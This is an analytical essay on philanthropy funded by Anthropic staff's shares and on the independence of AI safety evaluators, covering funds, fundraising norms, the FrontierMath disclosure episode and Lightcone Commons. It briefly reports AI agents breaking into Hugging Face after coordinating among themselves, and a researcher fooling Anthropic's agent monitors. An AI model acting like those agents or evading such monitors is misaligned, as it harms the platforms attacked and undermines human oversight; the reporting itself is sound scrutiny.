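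Anthropic's founders and staff are likely to start their giving with people they know. Transformer names Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as advisers well placed to receive the donations. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, though a spokesperson said they had moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence team combined.

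Effective altruism's influence on Anthropic's staff as a whole is easy to exaggerate. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reports that at least 50 current and former employees have pledged a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, which effective altruists founded. The Financial Times counted more than 60, equal to only about 1% of the present staff. But those who pledged include Dario Amodei, who joined Giving What We Can in 2010 as its 43rd member, and his fellow Anthropic founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark. The people closest to the movement therefore include several of those with the most to give, and newer colleagues may follow their example.

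The established funders have so many ties to one another that donors who pick different advisers may still rely on the same opinions. If 80% of the 2,650 employees used four advisers, and all four asked the same two experts about a new research group, more than 2,000 donors would be relying on those two experts' opinions of the group.

Shared views could also narrow the kinds of work that get funded. Transformer expects plenty of money for alignment research and practical proposals on governing AI, but little for groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful systems. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Self-selection could also explain such a pattern, since people who think AI development should stop are unlikely to work at Anthropic and therefore unlikely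 to own its shares. Former employees may bring more variety. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic and has warned that superintelligence could escape human control, is among those who took the pledge.

Donations from Anthropic's staff create a more serious conflict of interest for nonprofits that evaluate the company's models, because they would rely on funding from people whose work they assess.

### The case for delegating

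An amateur donor who avoids advisers may still make a worse choice. If 500 employees each spent 10 hours researching each of the same 20 charities, they would spend 100,000 hours in total, and none would get beyond a charity's website and a few conversations. A fund could spend 100 hours on each charity, for a total of only 2,000. It could also keep former employees' comments about a charity confidential, and notice if two donors were about to fund the same project.

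Experience helps most when something has gone wrong before. A fund manager who has watched a group double its staff too quickly will ask how a fast-growing group is managed, when its growth may simply impress a newcomer. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Garg has an interest in saying so because he helps donors for a living, but the FTX Future Fund's troubles support his claim.

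One reader of Transformer's article asked why anyone should worry if people gave billions to carefully checked charities that could save millions of lives, just because they trusted someone else's research. The argument is strong for malaria nets, because many trials have measured what nets do and donors don't have to rely much on an adviser's personal taste. AI safety advisers have no comparable trials. They may know much more than an Anthropic engineer about which groups are honest and well run, but their opinion on which research will matter is closer to an informed guess. A donor could reasonably accept their advice about the groups and get a second opinion about the research.

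Some AI safety donors at Anthropic are not amateurs in that second sense, because they do the research themselves. An employee who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may judge a proposal in that field better than any full-time grantmaker. Delegating every donation decision would waste that employee's expertise.

### When every charity calls

Anthropic's staff have already met charity representatives at the company's San Francisco offices, according to Takvim. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that funds research on wild animal welfare, has met a couple of employees. He told the Associated Press that anyone who found their contact details would soon be "knocking down their door", and that his group tries to be gentle and slow. He thought his relationships with donors' advisers might matter more.

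Each charity has good reason to approach staff directly, but all of them are worse off if they all do it. Suppose 300 charities would otherwise share $600 million equally, at $2 million each. If only one of them spends $150,000 on a fundraiser to court Anthropic's staff, it might raise its share by a fifth, to $2.4 million, and gain $250,000 overall. If all 300 do the same, each still gets $2 million, but together they have spent $45 million that could have gone to their work. A charity that then stopped on its own would lose donations to the others.

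The pitches also burden donors. An employee who gave each of the 300 charities half an hour would spend 150 hours, nearly four working weeks, listening to pitches and would have to turn most of them down. Some staff have found the pitches stressful even when they planned to donate the money.

Charities may also become less honest. A group that wants to reduce chicken suffering might present its project as climate policy because the donor cares about the climate. Someone might ask an employee for advice and then bring up a grant. People who hand out money notice that acquaintances start to agree with them more and laugh harder at their jokes. Once donors suspect dishonesty, they have to check claims more carefully and may doubt their friendships, which hurts honest applicants too.

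Laura McGarry, a fundraising consultant, told The New Indian Express that charities that already know the newly rich are best placed, and that those that first approach them after the payday seem to want only money. This is sensible advice for one charity, but if hundreds follow it, they will make the rush worse by courting donors earlier, before anyone has shares to give.

### Rules of conduct, and an objection to them

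Fundraisers within effective altruism have suggested that charities take their proposals to funds and advisers instead of individual employees, describe each project's real purpose, and avoid disguising pitches as social occasions or requests for advice. Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving has similarly urged organisations to invest in "high-integrity conduct" before the money arrives, partly because he expects more press attention.

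Nobody can enforce these rules on every charity. In the example above, a group gains most by breaking them when everyone else obeys, because it is then the only one calling and has the donors' attention to itself. Funds could punish offenders by refusing them grants, but this would give the funds even more power. More simply, employees could announce that they will not consider unsolicited pitches, and then keep to it.

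The rule about using funds has met the strongest objection. There are few funds, their managers hold similar views, and if most gifts pass through them, a few dozen people will control much of the movement's money. An animal welfare donor who made this objection accepted that funds reduce dishonest pitching, but expected them to reduce experiments and risky projects too. The donor considered the FTX Future Fund's regranting program a better model because it gave many more people the power to make grants.

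Defenders of the funds replied that FTX had hired staff to run its regranting programme, and that Anthropic's employees don't have the time or desire to build one. The defenders also expected regranting to waste a lot of money. The objector agreed, but thought the best projects would be worth the waste. FTX's results don't show who was right, because its staff would have been happy to make most of the regrants themselves.

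If a rule directed 300 charities to approach five fund managers instead of 2,650 employees, the charities would waste much less time in total. But each manager's favour would become far more valuable, so charities would have more reason to flatter the managers or copy their vocabulary. People who propose the rule may also work for funds or advise donors, as its main advocate does, and would gain from it.

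The rules about honesty do not have this drawback, because a charity can tell the truth to 5 people or to 2,000. They are worth adopting whether or not the funds become dominant. Charities could also publish their proposals where any donor can read them, which would let employees look for projects without being pursued by fundraisers. Lightcone Commons is trying something similar and lets donors choose among judges.

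### Money that waits in donor-advised funds

Much of the staff's money may pass through donor-advised funds. Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, such as Daffy. The accounts suit people who receive a fortune all at once, but donors get the tax deduction when they contribute and face no general deadline for making grants, so a busy donor loses nothing personally by waiting another year to decide.

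Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, expects AI workers to give faster than earlier generations because they can see what AI is already doing, though he has a commercial reason to be optimistic. David Callahan, who founded the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly or not at all in the early years because they are busy. He still expects Anthropic's founders to keep their promises eventually.

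Donors who give regularly can still leave a lot of money unspent. Suppose an employee puts $10 million into an account, gives away 10% of the balance at the start of each year, and earns 5% on the rest. After ten years, the account still holds about $5.7 million. If the employee gave only 5% a year, the account would hold almost as much as it started with.

Waiting gives donors time to learn which groups do good work, and gives the field time to train more people to spend the money well. It also lets the account swap its Anthropic shares for safer investments. But safety research may be worth more now than after much more powerful systems exist.

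Suppose the value of such research falls by 20% a year and the account earns 7%. After three years, a dollar grows to $1.23, but each dollar then does only 51% as much good, so the delay loses about 37% of the value. The donor's later grants would have to be about 60% better than the present ones to compensate. That might be possible for someone who would otherwise choose a charity with little thought, but it is unlikely for someone who could use a competent fund today. Such an improvement also assumes that the donor spends the three years learning, but many will be busy working.

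A donor can limit the danger by setting a date for giving away the money. An employee might give a third of the account to an established fund immediately, spend another third over the next two years on projects they choose themselves, and instruct the sponsor to give whatever remains to a named charity in 2030. The instruction has little force if the employee can cancel it, but the money will still go to the charity if they are too busy to act.

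Charities face the opposite risk of acting too soon. Jeff Kaufman, who directs part of SecureBio, reasoned in late 2025 that donations made before the Anthropic money arrived would be worth more than donations made afterwards, and planned his own giving accordingly. This makes sense for an individual donor, but a charity that hires staff on the same expectation could run out of money if the shares fall or the employees wait to donate. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has prepared more cautiously by building a supply of cheap mobile phones for future recipients. An AI safety group could likewise write plans and train managers in 2026, but wait to sign long leases or offer permanent jobs until donors have transferred their shares.

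## Evaluators of AI companies and money from those companies' staff

Some nonprofits test AI companies' models, investigate their accidents or report on their conduct. Anthropic's staff may soon be among the richest donors who understand that work. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models. According to Transformer, the new version recommends that large AI companies commission independent reviews of their safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the groups that might do these reviews. A reviewer that owned Anthropic shares would plainly break the rule, but it is less clear how the rule applies to one that depends on donations from shareholders.

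### Who accepts what

METR, which studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), has the strictest policy. It takes no payment from AI companies and "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", where "frontier" means the most advanced. METR repeats the rule next to the donation link in *Why donate?*

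METR used to be more flexible about money from AI companies' staff. In an earlier fundraising appeal, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, was open to gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. By March 2026, METR was telling Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that it had been stricter in practice. The current rule covers staff at every level, including the most junior engineers.

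The other groups vary widely:

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Gifts from their staff | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | refuses payment, accepts free use of models | refuses | late 2026 |
| Epoch AI | accepts paid work and discloses it | no rule on its funding page | late 2026 |
| FAR.AI | at most 10% of yearly revenue | no rule on its transparency page | late 2026 |
| Redwood Research | advises companies, no payment rule on its home page | no rule on its home page | late 2026 |
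| Center for AI Safety | not stated | no published rule | March 2026 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | not stated | no published rule | March 2026 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | refuses money from frontier developers | currently refuses | March 2026 |

The last three rows come from Transformer, which the Tarbell Center publishes, so it was describing its own publisher's rule. A group without a published rule may still turn down gifts privately, but outsiders cannot check.

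*We are committed to transparency* caps FAR.AI's revenue from for-profit AI developers and from charities acting for them. With yearly revenue of $30 million, FAR.AI could take up to $3 million from such clients. It keeps the right to publish what it learns, except for confidential information, and has turned down contracts that restricted that right. The cap does not mention personal gifts from a client's employees, which could exceed the client's own payments.

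Another evaluator, Apollo Research, is more accepting of payment. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as in larger and older industries. Financial auditors, for example, charge the companies they audit. Fees would let evaluators grow without donors, but a client that disliked a report could hire a more lenient evaluator the following year.

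Rules about money also don't cover personal ties. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter from directly covering a company if, for instance, the reporter's spouse works there. Few such rules exist for researchers, although Karnofsky describes many Anthropic employees as socially integrated into the AI safety community.

An evaluator that refuses donations from AI companies' staff can still receive their money through a fund. METR's supporters include the Astralis Foundation and pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy. According to Transformer, both are likely to receive donations from Anthropic's staff. Suppose those staff supply 60% of a pooled fund, and the fund supplies a quarter of an evaluator's budget. Then 15% of the budget comes from Anthropic's staff, though none of them chose the evaluator. This is much better than a direct gift, because no employee can threaten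 to stop paying. But the fund's manager still has to keep donors happy. An evaluator could ask its funders each year what share of their money comes from AI company staff, and publish the answers.

Refusing gifts is especially expensive for METR. Barnes explains that it hires people who might otherwise work at AI companies, where salaries have risen sharply, and that fundraising limits its recruiting. The companies' success therefore raises METR's costs, while its own rule keeps it from sharing in the proceeds. METR seems to be coping so far, and its *Progress Report* (2026) credits "generous support from donors" with helping it hire researchers, an experienced chief operating officer and policy staff.

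Independence from AI companies can also leave a group dependent on another funder. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists donations of $70,000 or more since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026, and all the other donors with published amounts gave about $2.2 million combined. Coefficient's share is about 96%, not counting small gifts and paid work. METR's list of supporters is much more varied, from the Pew Charitable Trusts to individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and does not include Coefficient.

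### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), has already been harmed by disclosing a contract poorly. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it had paid mathematicians to write. OpenAI had funded the work, but Epoch did not disclose this publicly until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and used FrontierMath to show how good the model was.

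TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) describes the complaints that followed. A contractor for Epoch wrote that many contributors had not known of OpenAI's involvement and should have had the chance to consider how their work might be used. Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, reported that six major contributors did not know that OpenAI alone would have access to the problems, and that most were unsure they would have taken part if they had known.

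Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted that Epoch had been wrong not to insist on telling its contributors about the partnership, which the contract barred it from revealing until around the time of o3's launch. He maintained that the benchmark was still sound. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, though only verbally, and Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI had not seen.

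The promise could not remove all of OpenAI's advantage. A company that never trains on a test can still use it to choose between versions of a model or to find the instructions that produce the highest score. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, personally believed OpenAI's result but told Reddit users that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had finished its own evaluation.

When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, far below the 25% or so that OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's score may have been higher partly because it used a different version of the model, more computing power and a different selection of problems. Still, Epoch published a result that embarrassed the company that had paid for the test, which is good evidence that the money did not stop it from reporting unfavorable results. The harm came from the earlier secrecy, which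 gave people a reason to doubt even honest results.

Epoch then changed its policy. In *What is Epoch?*, Epoch concedes that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in OpenAI models' scores. It promises to keep ownership of future benchmarks, to give AI companies equal access (for example by letting any of them pay for it), and to disclose such arrangements without being asked. Its funding page now lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI in 2026. Epoch also says it seeks full editorial independence when choosing partners.

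Under its new policy, Epoch gives the size of most large donations but not what the companies paid, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI is a minor client or an important one. Epoch also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares within a diversified portfolio. It argues that this gives it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. The holdings also benefit Epoch, at least slightly, when investors are excited about AI, and its research can influence that excitement.

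### What a company can withhold

Evaluators need access from AI companies as well as money. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate, and they spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents had joined the attack after finding a way to communicate.

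METR took no payment for this work, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. METR stated that the report noted any removal by OpenAI that mattered to the conclusions.

According to a footnote in the report, the investigators knew that a report the company disliked might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders after the next accident, and this affected judgment calls during drafting and negotiation over what to remove. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for the admission, but the footnote shows that a group can take no money from a company and still have to consider how the company will react. A reader of the LessWrong edition of *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of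 access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, by law if necessary, which METR cannot obtain by changing its donation policy.

Access has not stopped METR from publishing unfavourable findings, however. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, four companies let it examine their most capable internal models. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software that watches Anthropic's agents for serious misbehaviour. METR published this result along with its view that the monitors would probably have caught the researcher if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

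Redwood's part in the OpenAI investigation drew attention to its funding. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025. Berger told Smith that this kind of safety infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations, because the next wave of donations comes from their shares.

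That description does not yet fit Redwood, whose grant came from Coefficient, an adviser funded mainly by a Facebook fortune. It would fit much better if Anthropic's staff became Coefficient's main donors. A report that lowered Anthropic's share price would then reduce the promised donations that evaluators hoped would fund them.

### What medicine learned about sponsors

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. The best summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that collects and assesses medical evidence. The review combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies.

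Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37, from 25 papers). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 other studies found that it worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). For side effects, the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, too wide to show a difference.

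Part of the gap may not reflect bias, since companies have reason to pay for trials of treatments they already expect to work. The sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual checks of method, and they were better at concealing from patients and doctors who had received which treatment. Any distortion therefore probably came from choices those checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. In six papers that examined this, the conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often.

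An evaluator could favour an AI company through its choice of tests, even if it ran every test competently and readers who checked the published work found nothing wrong with it. For example, it might test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, where the company has good safeguards, and postpone testing whether the company can detect sabotage by the model.

Gifts from employees differ from sponsorship in ways that should make them less dangerous. A drug company typically pays for a study of a particular product, may help design the study, and can refuse to hire the researchers again. An employee who gives to a nonprofit's general budget has no contract and usually no say in what it studies. If 1,000 employees each give $5,000 to an evaluator that spends $10 million a year, they supply half of its budget, but if one of them stops giving in anger, the evaluator loses only 0.05% of it.

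Having many donors doesn't protect an evaluator if they all leave for the same reason. Those 1,000 donors own shares in one company, work in the same offices and would all hear about the same damaging report. If 600 of them stopped giving, the evaluator would lose 30% of its income, even if none had ever tried to influence it. Nobody can estimate the size of this effect from the Cochrane figures. They fit the FrontierMath contract much better, because in that case a company paid for a specific piece of work and controlled when the public could learn of it.

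### How a field could drift without anyone steering it

In March 2026 one critic combined these concerns in an argument that does not assume anyone acts in bad faith. In the critic's account, effective altruists who thought AI safety mattered went to work at AI companies, some of which made them rich. They now plan to give money to groups their own movement recommends, including groups that monitor their employers. The critic argued that donors favour work compatible with what their company does, so groups that do such work grow faster, and after some years the field has fewer people who could argue that the company should be stopped.

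On this view, capture begins when a group depends so heavily on its donors that it could not risk losing them by publishing something that threatened them, even if it has found nothing of the kind so far. This is a sensible definition, but it makes capture hard to observe. A group that has never withheld a finding may be independent, or it may never have had a finding that threatened its donors. Its finances are a better guide. A group that has two years of savings and gets no more than a tenth of its income from a company's staff could clearly afford to lose those donors.

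The argument's first step is that donors will prefer compatible work. This seems likely on average, because of who chooses to join Anthropic and because years among like-minded colleagues can narrow a person's views while seeming to teach them something. But staff disagree with one another, and employees of drug companies give to groups that criticise the industry. One Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company thinks the shares have little effect on his or her decisions. METR has also turned down donations to protect its impartiality, so some people whose ties could have compromised it evidently wanted to fund scrutiny.

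If the preference comes from who joins the company rather than from the shares they own, making employees sell their shares would not change where they give. A ban on their gifts would protect the groups that adopted it, but the money would go to other groups.

New donations can reduce some groups' share of a field's funding even as their budgets grow. Suppose a field spends $100 million a year, half on groups that help companies make their models safer and half on groups that campaign for binding limits. New donors add $100 million and give 90% of it to the first kind. Those groups now have $140 million and the campaigners have $60 million. The campaigners have 20% more money, but their share has fallen from 50% to 30%. They may also have to pay more for staff, because the better-funded groups are hiring from the same pool.

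So far, the evidence is weak for the last step, that fewer people will say unwelcome things. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists Google DeepMind among the companies it advises. Yet in November 2026 Redwood Research argued in a post that Google DeepMind's safety reports on its Gemini 4 models don't show that the risk of losing control of them is low. The essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives another example. SaferAI, which rates how companies handle risk, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has lowered its score from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5.

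All of this criticism is about how companies should do better, which a company can tolerate more easily than a demand to stop. But Redwood's researchers went further in the same month, writing that they would like to restrict how much computing power companies use to improve their models, perhaps through legislation. A limit on every company would hurt Anthropic less than a limit on Anthropic alone, but one would still not expect a captured group to propose it.

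### PauseAI US and Coefficient Giving

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US believes the drift has already begun, and has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her suspicion is understandable, because Karnofsky has ties to both Coefficient and Anthropic, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

Coefficient's clearest answer is general. When Smith raised the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said that Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes in disputes between AI companies as others did. Good Ventures had also moved its Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. The *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* of Open Philanthropy, Coefficient's predecessor, includes a section on conflicts in investigating and recommending grants. But a policy about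 staff members' personal ties may not cover a shared belief that Anthropic is one of the better companies.

Several explanations for the refusal don't involve serving Anthropic. Grantmakers may think that a pause is unachievable, or that protests will turn politicians against more modest laws. Moskovitz has said that political grants can cause him a lot of trouble, and US law restricts what a foundation can spend on lobbying. Coefficient may also have doubted that this group would use the money well. Its grants to Redwood count against the simplest version of Elmore's charge, since a funder devoted to protecting AI companies would be unlikely to fund people who want to limit those companies' computing power.

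Nobody outside Coefficient can tell which of these reasons decided the matter. Coefficient could help by publishing its general reasons for turning down campaign groups. If it also refused groups that campaigned only against OpenAI, political caution would be the more likely explanation. If it funded those groups and refused only the ones that criticised Anthropic, Elmore would have a much stronger case.

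PauseAI US, though, may be just as short of money whether a funder sincerely thinks a pause is a bad idea or is protecting a friend's company. Either way, it needs donors with different views, and those donors raise problems of their own. One proposal for PauseAI would have large donors declare any major financial interest in AI, because someone who had bet against Anthropic might want protests aimed at Anthropic and not at OpenAI. The board would approve the gifts and return any that came with an attempt to influence strategy.

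### Predictions for 2031

The critic who described the drift also wrote down what would show it to be real within five years:

- Money derived from Anthropic shares will make up a dominant share of AI safety nonprofits' funding, meaning more than 40%.
- Groups that have recommended binding limits on AI developers will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or from outside the industry.

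Anthropic-derived money is quite likely to pass 40% of total AI safety funding. If all other funders stayed at the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026, this would take about $1.23 billion a year. At $95 a share, staff would reach that amount by giving AI safety 16% of their pledges and the company's match, spread over ten years. If the other funders doubled their giving, staff would need to give 32%. The founders' much larger pledges could make up any shortfall. Some money is hard to classify, since Tallinn's grants may come partly from Anthropic shares.

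However, the share of the whole field's money that comes from Anthropic's staff is a poor measure of how much the company's evaluators depend on them. The staff could fund half of all AI safety research while METR took nothing from them. An evaluator needs tens of millions of dollars a year, which a few foundations with no ties to AI could supply. Evaluators could also become dependent on Anthropic's staff even if the staff provided only a tenth of the field's money.

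The slow growth in the second prediction could have other causes. Groups that want binding limits tend to lobby, and for legal and political reasons, foundations have avoided lobbying since long before Anthropic had money to give. Slow growth would therefore be evidence of capture only if it was slower among groups whose proposals would hurt Anthropic. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action also shows that money from an AI company can support some kinds of regulation.

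METR may never provide a fair test of the third, because the exception already applies to it. Its money comes from foundations and individuals outside the AI companies, the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small contract with the European AI Office. The critic can attribute fast growth at METR to those sources, and slow growth might be due to a shortage of suitable researchers.

The same critic said it would count against the argument if more than half of the field's money came from outside the industry, or if safety groups' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic. The first result is compatible with the prediction it is supposed to contradict, since both would be true if Anthropic's shares supplied 45% of the money and people outside the industry supplied the other 55%.

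New donors with no stake in AI companies could help most to prevent the drift, as METR's list of supporters shows. Government money can help too, though it isn't always separate from the companies. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, lists both companies among the backers of Britain's Alignment Project. Refusing money from AI companies' staff, as METR does, protects only the group that refuses, and this becomes harder to sustain as rivals that accept the money offer higher salaries. An evaluator that wants to stay independent would do well to find other donors before Anthropic's staff can sell their shares in 2027.

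## Lightcone Commons and the problem of choosing whom to trust

Many charities will want money from Anthropic's staff, most of whom have little free time to work out which ones to believe. In July 2026 Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a website to help busy donors give well. Donors can read the applications, choose among paid judges, and see which grants would result before they commit any money. Lightcone Commons calls these judges evaluators, but unlike METR, which evaluates AI models, they assess grant proposals.

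### What Habryka and Mowshowitz expect to go wrong

Habryka believes that the vast majority of people who try to give away many millions do it badly. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the platform's first evaluators, expects the same of people made rich by AI. He thinks that by default they will choose safe and obvious charities, or rely on large intermediaries that avoid odd projects and repeat one another's mistakes. He also expects some to let people with other interests steer them, some to fall for frauds, and much of the money to go undonated for years.

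The evidence is strongest for delay, which is common among the newly rich, and for shared mistakes, because the established AI safety funders have many ties to one another. It is less clear that these funders are too cautious, since Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant to a new organisation.

The warnings about capture and fraud rest more on experience, such as Mowshowitz's account of the 2021 round. FTX was a case of theft by a donor, not an applicant, and the evidence about dishonest applicants is mostly anecdotal. For example, one of Habryka's readers had seen manipulative people win grants. The study of MacKenzie Scott's gifts found few major problems, but a fraudulent recipient was unlikely to report its own fraud.

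Habryka and his colleagues built software that other funders have used to distribute more than $100 million, so their experience deserves some weight, but they also charge for the solution they offer.

### What the platform changes

The platform uses a version of the S-process, the simulation behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but opens it to many donors. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join after a call with Habryka, who checks that they will treat applications as sensitive and have a fair chance of giving at least $50,000 in the coming round. Donors can rank evaluators, fund projects directly, or bring their own evaluator.

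Evaluators can stick to subjects they know, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders had to skim everything. Applicants no longer need an early grant to compete on equal terms. Charities, individuals, companies and lobbying groups can all apply, though some donors can fund only charitable work. No donor or evaluator can block another donor's grant.

At the end of a round, donors lock in their amounts and have two months to pay. Habryka will permanently ban any donor who doesn't, and try to find a replacement donor. In his announcement, he tells applicants to expect the money within a month, so a group that hires on that basis could run short even if every donor pays on time.

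Other donors already decide late, including those in the Audacious Project, a donors' group based at TED, the conference organisation. AP's *TED’s Audacious Project raised $1B from donors in 2 days* (2026) reports that 35 families met in California and committed $1.03 billion to more than a dozen nonprofits, after the project had spent over a year choosing the groups and improving their plans. Donors join by invitation and must be willing to give at least $10 million. Donors who are shown everything first still may not study it. One of them told AP that some people arrive with a heavily annotated binder, while others watch the videos and see what interests them.

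### Splitting the bill

Lightcone Commons points out that investors want to be first into a good company because early money buys a larger share of it. Donors want to be last, because they can spend their money on something else if others pay for a good project. On the platform, donors who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round.

For example, Mei is giving $2 million and would fund a project up to $100,000. Tom is giving $1 million and would fund it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and Tom pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Mei pays about $67,000 and Tom about $83,000.

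Now Ravi joins with $1 million and would also fund the project up to $150,000. Mei pays half of the first $100,000, and the other two pay a quarter each. Tom and Ravi then split the last $50,000, so each of the three pays $50,000. The project still gets $150,000, so the only effect of Ravi's contribution is to free about $17,000 of Mei's money and $33,000 of Tom's for whatever they rank next. A donor who backs a popular project may therefore, in effect, be funding the other donors' next choices.

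Donors still have an incentive to let others pay under this rule. In the two-donor case, if Mei hides her interest, Tom pays the full $150,000 and she saves $67,000. She could also put only $1 million through the platform and give the rest privately, which would cut her share to $50,000. When one donor changes an amount, the others may respond, and the round ends only once everyone has approved the result. If they keep reacting to one another, Habryka can arrange a compromise or remove a donor. Lightcone Commons describes the rule as imperfect but good enough. That seems right while the donors know one another, but it may be harder to maintain with hundreds of strangers.

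### What the evaluators' fee rewards

Donors pay 5% on top of their grants, with discounts for the largest. Lightcone Commons keeps 3%, and 2% goes to the evaluators whose recommendations the donors followed. If donors gave $20 million in a round, all on evaluators' advice, the evaluators would share $400,000. The seven evaluators Habryka had confirmed for the first round would each get about $57,000 if they split this equally, or $229,000 a year if all four quarterly rounds were that large. Habryka expects a new evaluator to work at least 60 to 80 hours in the first round and 20 to 30 in each later one. This pay could attract good evaluators to a field that has too few.

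However, the fee depends on how much money an evaluator directs, regardless of what the money achieves. An evaluator earns the same $40,000 for sending $2 million to one famous laboratory as for dividing it among 40 unknown researchers, which takes far longer. Habryka himself thinks many of the most effective grants are small. An evaluator who advises donors to wait for better projects earns nothing.

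The fee also gives evaluators a reason to court donors. They can do this by explaining their reasoning well, which helps everybody, or by sounding more certain than they are and praising the kinds of projects donors already like. Some of the influence-seeking could move from applicants to evaluators.

Reputation limits the damage, since donors can drop an evaluator after any round, and someone like Mowshowitz would risk his reputation as well as his fee. Lightcone Commons could also hold back half of each fee for three years and pay it only if an outside reviewer still thought the grants had been sensible. It already rewards past choices in its programme for direct grantors, who make quick grants from donors' money much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators do. If the next round supports the same project, the round's money first repays the direct grantor. Like the speculators,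 direct grantors can gain as much by guessing what later judges will like as by finding what works.

### Evaluators from one community

Besides Habryka and Mowshowitz, the evaluators confirmed at launch were Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI; Caleb Parikh, who runs the ARM Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund; and Elizabeth Van Nostrand, the freelance researcher who tried to return part of her FTX grant. All seven, and most of the people Habryka hoped to recruit next, come from the overlapping circles around AI safety, effective altruism and LessWrong.

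He had earlier treated such connections as an advantage. His previous platform, Lightspeed Grants, chose about five evaluators for their "general reasoning ability and networks including applicants/references", according to *launching lightspeed grants apply by july 6th*. It recommended $9.62 million in grants in 2023, by the Survival and Flourishing Fund's count. An evaluator who has worked with an applicant may know things that an application form would not reveal, such as a failure to finish projects, but applicants whom nobody in the network knows have only the form to support them.

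Several evaluators also belong to groups that need donations. Habryka's announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, contains no conflict-of-interest rule like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Giving Tuesday* (1 December 2026) both promoted the platform and sought $650,000 for Balsa Research, the nonprofit he founded to campaign against an American shipping law. He was open about both, and nothing suggests that he favours applicants who support Balsa. But a donor who trusts his advice on AI may also give to Balsa, and an applicant who wants his approval has a reason to donate.

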